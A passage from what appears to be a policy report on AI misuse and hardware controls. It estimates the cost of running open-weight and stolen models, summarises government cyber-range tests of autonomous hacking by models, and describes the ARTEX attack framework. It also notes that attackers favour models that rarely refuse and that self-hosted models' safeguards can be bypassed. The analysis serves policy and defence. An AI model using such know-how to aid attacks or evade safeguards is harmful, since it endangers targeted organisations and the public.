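The last row comes from Hyperstack, another rental company, which ran Kimi K3 on four servers of H100s the day after Moonshot released the weights. The official instructions did not list the H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, as suitable. The model was answering questions eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software. Both prices come from the sellers, who want to show that customers can run the model on their machines.

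Buying the 32 H100s at their release price of $34,000 each would cost about $1.1 million, before servers, networking and electricity. That would pay for nearly two years of continuous rental at Hyperstack's price. Someone who needs the model for a day could rent Runpod's server for about $1,700. Runpod bills by the second and says setup takes about an hour, mostly to download the file and load it into memory.

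Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists configurations that include 16 GB300s and 48 GB200s. These much larger setups suit a company that wants to serve many customers quickly. An attacker with a few tasks to run can use the minimum.

For most people, a private copy is a waste of money. Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output. At 118 tokens a second, an hour of continuous output would cost about $6.40, plus a charge for the input. The private server costs $72 an hour whether it handles one conversation or sixteen, so it becomes competitive when all sixteen are running and each costs $4.50 an hour. Otherwise the extra money mainly buys privacy and the freedom to modify the model, which are worth more to a criminal than to an ordinary customer.

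A patient user might not need AI chips at all. Runpod mentions a version of Kimi K3 that the start-up Unsloth has compressed to 594 gigabytes, partly by storing many parameters in about one bit each. A large ordinary server can hold it in standard memory. Epoch warns that methods like these usually reduce speed or quality a lot. Slow output may be tolerable for someone asking a few questions, but much less so for someone running an automated agent that takes thousands of steps.

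Smaller models are also catching up with the largest ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its developers rank it first or second among the open-weight models they compared on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with software tools. It beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use, but did worse than the closed models on expert-level science. Compressed to 0.54 bytes per parameter, it would need about 200 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s or one B300. At the rental prices above, that is $6 to $9 an hour. The developers chose the tests, and compression could lower the scores, so these results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. Even so, a few chips can now run a model that competes with hosted ones on some practical tasks, and nobody could identify a customer renting three H100s from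 the size of the order.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

Most people who want to run a model at home have one graphics card. Epoch AI has estimated how far the best models that can run on one card lag behind the best models overall.

Epoch first used the memory formula to estimate the largest model that would fit on one graphics card. An RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time of the study, has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes, the slightly larger unit that software uses. Epoch set aside 6.6 gibibytes for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 for other software. The rest could hold about 40 billion parameters at four bits each. The previous top card, the RTX 4090, could hold about 27 billion.

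Epoch then collected the scores of the best open-weight models under each limit and the scores of the best models overall. It fitted a straight line through each group and measured the average time lag between them. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, the lag was 6.3 months. On two tests of knowledge and reasoning, it was 7.3 and 7.4 months. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, it was 12.4 months. Epoch summarises the lag as 6 to 12 months.

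The main weakness is that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so Epoch thinks the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since voters ask their own questions, which developers can't prepare for as easily. However, small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

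The assumption about working space is also generous. Models that reason before answering can write 20,000 tokens per question, and Epoch estimates that this needs a cache of about 15 gigabytes. On an RTX 5090, a cache that size would leave room for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. But Epoch counted only models that fit entirely on the card. A user can run a larger model, though more slowly, by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory.

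### From hosted to home in eight months

OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, shows how quickly a capability can spread. OpenAI released the full version in December 2024, and people could use it only through OpenAI's servers. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in Epoch's data.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it presented as comparable to o1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at four bits per parameter it takes up about 360 gigabytes. That is far too much for a home computer but fits easily on one server with eight H100s. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers. The one with about 32 billion parameters could run on a gaming graphics card, but it scored only 41.

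At the end of July 2025, the Chinese developer Qwen released a model with about 31 billion parameters that scored 53. By this measure, anyone with a good gaming PC could now have a capability that had existed only on OpenAI's servers, less than eight months after o1 came out. But o1 still scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 75 to the Qwen model's 71, and it kept a small lead with voters on LM Arena.

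The step from hosted to downloadable took about seven weeks in this case, which is unusually fast. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag for open-weight models of any size at 5 to 22 months, and in May 2026 it put the lag at about four months.

Kimi K3, released after that estimate, shows why a single number for the lag can mislead. Moonshot AI's download page for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists a score of 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But all six models in that comparison score between 91 and 94.1, so the test now barely distinguishes them. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Kimi K3 scores 23.4 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3. The gap was even wider in the government hacking tests described above. Someone who needs a skill that open-weight developers have neglected could wait much longer than four months for it.

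If the 6-to-12-month lag still holds, models that match the test scores of July 2026's best models should run on a single gaming card between January and July 2027. This forecast is rough because Epoch's data stop in August 2025, and the best models have since come to rely on longer reasoning and longer tasks, which take up more of a small card's memory.

### Cheaper at a fixed level, dearer at the frontier

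Prices are another way to measure how quickly capabilities spread. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the lowest prices that companies charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. To calculate the cost of a whole benchmark run, they combined these prices with the number of tokens each model used on a set of competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. Price per token would have been a worse measure, because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

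Among models with the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on the mathematics problems. The software estimate was also about 5-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

Some of this comes from competition between companies, which has little to do with hardware. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so none can charge much more than the models cost to run. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and mathematics. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, the researchers attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to better models and software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts this figure and notes that it is close to the yearly gain in training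 efficiency. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the GPQA estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5-fold to nearly 7-fold.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The exact rates are uncertain because they rest on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark. In one case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on a set of visual puzzles in 2024.

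The two trends are compatible because one tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score, and the other tracks the cost of reaching the best score available, which keeps rising. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference gets ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. By their ranges, if the best result on a task costs $100 today, the same result would cost $10 to $20 next year, while next year's best result would cost $300 to $1,800.

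Which trend matters for misuse depends on the harm. If a harm requires a given level of absolute capability, the falling price matters more, because each year poorer actors can afford that capability. Prices fell fastest for the highest band of GPQA scores, by 31-fold a year compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. If attackers instead have to outdo defenders who use the latest models, as may happen in hacking, the rising price matters more and favours whoever has more hardware.

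Gundlach and colleagues find that progress on GPQA Diamond had largely levelled off among models that stayed under a fixed cost per run, which seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that small models that run on gaming cards follow the frontier at a steady distance. This may be partly because one budget limits spending per run and the other limits hardware. When a model reasons for longer, someone who pays by the token is charged more, while someone who owns a gaming card mostly waits longer and uses a little more electricity, and can leave the card running overnight. Extra reasoning therefore raises the price of a hosted answer much more than it increases the hardware a home user needs, at least until the KV cache fills the card.

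### Running thousands of copies

One copy of a model can do one person's work, perhaps faster. Some kinds of misuse, such as attacking thousands of targets or running a long search in parallel, would need many copies at once, and therefore substantial hardware.

Runpod's server runs 16 long conversations with Kimi K3 at a time. At that rate, 1,000 simultaneous copies would need 63 servers with a total of 504 chips, and would cost about $4,500 an hour, or $3.3 million a month. Ten thousand copies would need 5,000 chips. Even if each chip drew only the 1.4 kilowatts assumed above for an H100, the site would need 7 megawatts, more than the 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier table.

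These are high estimates, because shorter conversations take less memory and large clusters use each chip more efficiently, which is partly why Moonshot advises using 64 or more chips. Smaller models also need much less hardware. An attacker sending simple fraudulent messages might manage with a 30-billion-parameter model, which can run many conversations at once on a single AI chip. A large operation therefore becomes conspicuous only if every copy of the model needs to be very capable.

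### Running stolen weights

The cost of running a stolen closed frontier model can be estimated in the same way, but with less certainty, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many parameters their models have. If the model were the size of Kimi K3, the file would fit on a portable hard drive and one rented server could run it for $72 an hour. If it were five times larger, it would need four such servers, at about $290 an hour. That is little money for anyone able to break into a leading AI company. The software could be a bigger obstacle. The vLLM developers had to redesign part of their program and write new code for Kimi K3's unusual architecture, even with Moonshot's cooperation. A thief who took only the weights would have to work out an unpublished architecture alone, so the company's code for running the model would be worth stealing too. Running thousands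 of copies would still take hundreds or thousands of chips, which a government could supply much more easily than a criminal group. If open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, much of what the thief gained would soon be free to download.

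## How much computing different kinds of misuse need

The hardware needed for an act of misuse depends on how capable the model has to be and how much work it has to do. A more capable model usually takes up more memory, so it needs more or better chips. More work takes more chip-hours, which an attacker can get by using more chips or running them for longer. Fraud, mass persuasion, cyberattacks and biological weapons differ widely in both requirements, so the claim that misuse needs scarce hardware can be true for only some of them.

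### Fraud and deepfakes

A fraudster mostly needs convincing text, voices and pictures, and small models have produced those for years. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, collects the evidence from experiments on people. Puri counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on one gaming card. In one experiment, a model with under a billion parameters made fake photographs of faces, and people recognised them as fake only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In another, people caught about 60% of synthetic voice recordings, some of them from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. People in such experiments also know to expect fakes, and the victim of a phone scam usually doesn't.

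The evidence on written fraud is less direct. Researchers found that Claude 3.5, a hosted model, wrote deceptive emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri points out that several open-weight models of about 32 billion parameters or fewer have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public vote on chatbot answers. Ranking higher in that vote doesn't prove that these models can write equally persuasive deceptive emails, but the inference seems fairly safe because the emails are short and simple.

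To estimate the hardware, Puri simulated four campaigns and based the size of each on real events.

| Campaign | Real events behind it | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | The network-equipment company Ubiquiti lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images | People downloaded the DeepNude app 95,000 times in its first week in 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |
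| Cloned voices | Phone scams in 2023 | Live replies within 1–2 seconds |
| Political botnet | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit in two weeks | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |

He ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2017, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each piece of content required. He then calculated each campaign's total many times, varying the model size, text length and number of items, and took his lower and upper bounds from the middle 95% of the results. He divided the lower bounds by ten to allow for more efficient software, and multiplied the upper bounds by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as background research on the victims.

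Ten V100s would provide more computing than the upper bound for any of the campaigns, and Puri puts their price on eBay at "mere thousands of dollars". Because the upper bounds include a tenfold margin, a single V100 would be enough for the original estimates, as long as the model fitted in its memory.

The V100 is an old data-centre chip, but the formulas above suggest that a gaming PC would also be enough. The largest version of the botnet writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. An RTX 5090 gaming card running a 30-billion-parameter model at four bits per parameter could write up to about 110 tokens a second. At that speed, it would finish the campaign in a little over a day.

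The simulation covers only the cost of producing the material. In the email campaign, for example, Puri assumes the attackers already have access to the company's accounts, and getting that access may be harder than writing the emails. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns. If they aren't, he expects they soon will be.

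He bases this on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests covering reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them were smaller than. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025.

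That rate is uncertain, because the size Puri tracked can fall when developers upload more small models, even if the best small model has not improved. Puri adds that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so the trend is also weak evidence about harder skills. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that models for home use trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

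It is harder to say how much real fraud depends on small models, because investigators rarely disclose which models criminals used. Puri cites a report that phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, rose by 1,265% between October 2022 and September 2023, as chatbots became popular. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove that chatbots caused the rise. DeepNude is a clearer case, since its developer adapted a lightweight image model. Copies of the app stayed in circulation after the original code went offline, and no control on data-centre chips would have stopped it.

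### Legitimate users of the same hardware

A government could try to catch such campaigns by lowering the compute threshold for its rules. To see who else this would affect, Puri estimated the compute used by five ordinary workloads. The table below compares them with two of the campaigns he considered. The campaign figures come from multiplying his ranges for the number and length of texts by two operations per parameter per token.

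| Workload | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for a company of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
| **Fraudulent emails to one company** | 10¹⁵–8 × 10¹⁷ |
| **Political botnet** | 10¹⁶–6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognising objects for four hours in a self-driving car | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine on a standard dataset | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

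Only the recommendation engine clearly needs more compute than both campaigns, and the call centre needs less than either, so these numbers don't support Puri's conclusion that every ordinary workload needs more than every campaign. The email-screening estimate may be too low, though, because Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. Correcting this would raise the estimate to about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the bottom of the botnet's range.

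His policy conclusion still holds, because it only requires the ranges to overlap. A reporting threshold low enough to catch the botnet would also catch a biology lab, a carmaker and an online shop, and there are far more of those than botnets. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 10¹⁸ FLOP in about 40 minutes, so nearly every business that uses AI seriously would have to report to the government.

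Inspecting the content might not help much either. Puri notes that a script for a fraudulent phone call can look very similar to an ordinary telemarketing script. The caller's intention and what happens to the money make the call criminal, and a chip's activity doesn't show either of them.

### Mass persuasion

Larger models don't seem to be much better than smaller ones at writing short political messages, so mass persuasion may not need a large model, though it may need more hardware than fraud if a campaign has to reach millions of people. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in 2025, in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. The experiment tested single messages, so a more capable model could still do better in a long conversation, where it has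 to answer objections and remember what the other person said.

Such conversations wouldn't take much hardware. Suppose a campaign holds a conversation of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, with each of a million people. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 17 days on one H100 at 40% of its peak. Chips usually achieve less than that when running a model, but even at a tenth of that efficiency, ten chips could finish in 17 days. The harder part would be getting a million people to talk to the model, which requires accounts, advertising or an existing audience. Social media companies are better placed than chip makers to notice such recruitment.

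Supporters of compute controls can reply that the controls at least limit the size of a campaign. Puri answers that scale doesn't reliably translate into impact, citing the Brexit botnet, whose roughly 65,000 posts may have influenced a major vote. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the number of posts doesn't establish that anyone changed their vote. Still, it shows that real campaigns have been small enough for a home computer to generate.

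### Cyberattack

Hacking is different because the best models have a large advantage over small ones and government testers have measured that advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

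AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally need a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

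The institute also runs longer tests on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out.

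AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to results from simulated networks because it has fewer of those results. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But in April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

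The tests were cheap to run. An attempt on a simulated network using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so a fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices. Other hosts might charge more or less, but the cost of computing would not deter a criminal who hoped to extract even a few thousand dollars from a company.

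#### Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 soon after its launch in July 2026. In the 41 Chrome tasks described earlier, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that, with credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. So Kimi K3 was the better of the two open-weight models at developing attacks on software.

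In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. These averages understate the gap because, according to TechInformed, later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model at step 17 has therefore probably done less than half the work.

Even so, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April, and about three months later a model that people could soon download had done it too. A success rate of one in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try ten companies and doesn't care which one he breaks into.

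Real attacks would probably fail more often than these tests. The testers had built a route for an attacker into the network and gave the models initial access to it. No defenders were watching, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. They call the results preliminary, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the Chrome tasks.

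#### A harder network

A later test shows how much closed models have improved. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no planned route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models months earlier, failed every time.

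A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The better model was also cheaper for this task, and a criminal could easily afford either.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that these models could reliably break into well-defended companies, but it does show that the skill needed for such an attack is much scarcer than the computing power.

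AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI forecasts that open-weight models may reach a comparable level in 2027. That fits the earlier estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag, which would run from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 to between January and April 2027. If the open-weight model were the size of Kimi K3 and also took 15.4 hours, renting Runpod's $72-an-hour server for the whole attack would cost about $1,100. The server could run up to 16 attacks at once for the same price.

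#### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals are already using AI agents against real companies, mostly without the best models. In November 2026, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in networks. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, but attackers have used it since at least August 2026. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

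ARTEX doesn't contain a model, so its users have to connect one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, the cheaper ones in its range, because they were inexpensive and capable enough and rarely refused requests. Attackers could also connect models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so their preference suggests that, for poorly defended targets, a cheap model that complies is more useful than a better one that might refuse or report them.

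Some attackers don't pay for the computing they use. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a report by Amazon on a campaign in which attackers stole access keys to AI services and used them to run the agents that looked for more keys. The victim is then billed for the computing, and an investigator who traces it will reach the victim first.

### Biological weapons

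AI could help someone make a biological weapon by giving advice or by designing biological molecules. General-purpose chatbots give advice, while specialised models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences design molecules.

#### Advice

Advice takes very little computing. A person who asked 100 questions and got a reasoned answer of 20,000 tokens to each would use 2 million tokens. The answers would cost $30 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, or a gaming card running a 40-billion-parameter model could generate them in about seven hours. A student might use a chatbot this much over a few weeks, so the amount of computing would not reveal what the person was doing.

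The hardware argument therefore depends on whether useful advice requires a model near the frontier. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked at this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from the company, by making a version that was as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This version still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI itself rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have been marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little new harm.

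This is reassuring about gpt-oss, though OpenAI was judging its own product. It is less reassuring about open-weight models in general, because the researchers compared gpt-oss with models people could already download. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass that test while the total risk keeps rising. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since o3 was a frontier model.

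Hosted models can also protect against misuse by refusing requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, and people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. Anyone who can't run a capable open-weight model has to put such questions to a company that may refuse them and keep a record. This is a benefit of scarce hardware, but it shrinks as better models fit on smaller machines.

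#### Design models

Specialised biological models can be far smaller than frontier chatbots. AlphaFold 2, the protein-shape model, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. That would require at most 29 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. The chips would cost about $1 million to buy, or $140,000 to rent at $2 per chip per hour, and would draw about 40 kilowatts. A university department could have a cluster that size without attracting attention.

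Running such a model takes even less computing. Puri estimates that predicting the shapes of 559 proteins with AlphaFold took between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in less than an hour. AlphaFold 2 is only a rough guide because it doesn't design new molecules, and models that do may need more or less computing. But a design model trained with a hundred times as much computing as AlphaFold 2 would still only reach the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP.

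These models are hard to build for other reasons. A developer needs suitable biological data and people who understand it, and someone has to test the designs in a laboratory, because a molecule that looks right on a computer may not work. Puri similarly argues that even if a general-purpose model could produce the structure of a virus, the user would need a laboratory to make it. He suggests identifying and protecting the materials and datasets that an attacker would need. This seems more promising than looking for 29 chips, although he warns that the critical points would be difficult to find and that many organisations would have to cooperate.

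### Capability, scale or neither

The table below sorts these kinds of misuse by what they need. The second column describes late 2026 and will go out of date fastest.

| Misuse | Does it need a model near the frontier? | Does it need a lot of hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfakes | No | No |
| Political botnet | No | No |
| Attack on a weakly defended network | No | No |
| Attack on a well-defended network | Yes | No |
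| Advice on biological weapons | Unclear | No |
| Biological design | No, but it needs a specialised model | Perhaps dozens of chips to train the model, and one to run it |
| Mass surveillance | No | Yes |

Fraud, deepfakes, botnets and attacks on poorly secured networks don't require the most capable AI models or large amounts of computing, so hardware controls can do almost nothing about them. These are also the kinds of AI misuse for which there is the most evidence today.

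Attacks on well-defended networks depend on frontier capability, and advice on biological weapons may as well. Hardware matters here mainly because frontier models are so expensive to train that only a few companies have the best ones at any time. The attacker's own hardware costs little by comparison. The companies can keep their models on their own servers with safeguards on, but this protection lasts only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model or steals a closed one. In hacking it has recently lasted 4 to 7 months, which is enough time for defenders to fix some of the weaknesses that the best models can find, if they have access to those models and use them.

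Very few kinds of misuse depend on scale alone. Puri accepts that mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones become more harmful as the operator adds computing power. To read 10,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 10 million people, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 170 H100s running continuously, or more if the chips ran less efficiently. But anyone who can collect messages from that many people is probably a government or a very large company, and could own 170 H100s openly.

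Unlike surveillance, a large cyber campaign needs many chips only if the attacker has to strike everywhere at once, for example because defenders would fix the weakness after the first few break-ins. Running 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 simultaneously would take about 500 chips. If the attacks can be spread out, one eight-chip server running 16 at a time, at 15.4 hours each, could get through 1,000 of them in 40 days, for about $69,000 in rent.

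## Who makes and who owns AI chips

The third premise of the hardware argument is that few firms make AI chips and few own them. This is largely true, but the number of firms involved grows at each successive stage of a chip's life, and a malicious buyer would normally appear only near the end.

### From design to data centre

A typical AI chip, such as Nvidia's B300, begins as a design. Five companies design most of the world's AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, and Nvidia and AMD each employ tens of thousands of people. The engineers design the chip for one factory's manufacturing process and send that factory files describing the chip's physical layout. The factory therefore has a complete drawing of the chip and an order from a named customer.

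That factory nearly always belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS. To make a chip, TSMC coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away part of the surface. It repeats this in layers over hundreds of steps. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so TSMC works in rooms cleaner than an operating theatre. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Customers had booked all the capacity of one planned TSMC factory in Arizona before construction began.

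The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML builds. One of these machines weighs 165 tons, so a buyer could hardly move it in secret. Epoch AI expects China to succeed in building its own advanced machines only after 2030.

The B300 also needs 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory makers in the 1990s. Most disappeared because factories take years to build, and new ones often opened after demand had fallen. That history has made the surviving firms cautious about expanding.

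TSMC then packages the chip by placing the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This packaging and the memory are the best places to count AI chips, because they have few other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2025 and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and other devices need those too. The order books of TSMC and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory would therefore show roughly how many AI chips the world outside China will soon get.

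The next step is to build the chip into a server, and many more companies can do that. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate from 2023 that Nvidia earned about 20% of its data-centre revenue from selling complete servers. Dell, Supermicro and others assembled or sold the rest of the servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Nvidia's accounts can therefore include the sale of a B300 but not the data centre it went to. To trace the chip, an investigator would need invoices from the assembler and any later reseller.

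Good records early in the chain may go unused. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. TSMC had the layouts for all of them, yet the dies still reached Huawei, which American rules were meant to cut off.

### Who owns the chips

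The five designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s.

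Universities and governments used to own a larger share of the computing power in large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

However, the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google and Meta use many of their own chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. All of the five big owners except Meta rent chips to outside customers. A government can therefore reach most of the world's AI chips through five companies, but those companies have many customers.

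The remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, is harder to trace. Chinese companies own about 1 million of these. The other 5 million or so belong to xAI, smaller cloud companies and a large group that Epoch can only label "Other". A criminal group that bought 32 H100s, enough to run Kimi K3, would own about one 150,000th of those 5 million.

### How analysts count chips

Most chip companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so You et al. estimate the numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, they take its reported revenue from AI computing, split it among chip models using what its executives tell investors, and divide each model's share by its estimated price.

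The researchers have had one chance to check their estimate against a sales figure from Nvidia. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The researchers' method gave revenue of about $126 billion for the same chips, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. The count is therefore uncertain by about a fifth, even for the best-documented product of the most open company.

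Estimating how many chips Google buys takes more guesswork. Google buys them through Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. You et al. attribute about $13 billion of this to custom processors, and about $12 billion of that to Google. They estimate the price of each chip by adding up the cost of its parts and assuming that Broadcom keeps around 60% of the price as profit. This gives $12,000 for Google's newest chip, while another research firm estimates $8,000. At the lower price, Google would have received 50% more chips for the same money.

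Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its Amazon estimate on two very large data centres that hold about 1.3 million of the company's chips, which it judges to be roughly half the total. Its Huawei estimate combines other analysts' figures, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. In most of the paper's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The estimates are precise enough to establish that Nvidia leads and that American companies own most of the chips, but too imprecise to show whether a few thousand chips are missing.

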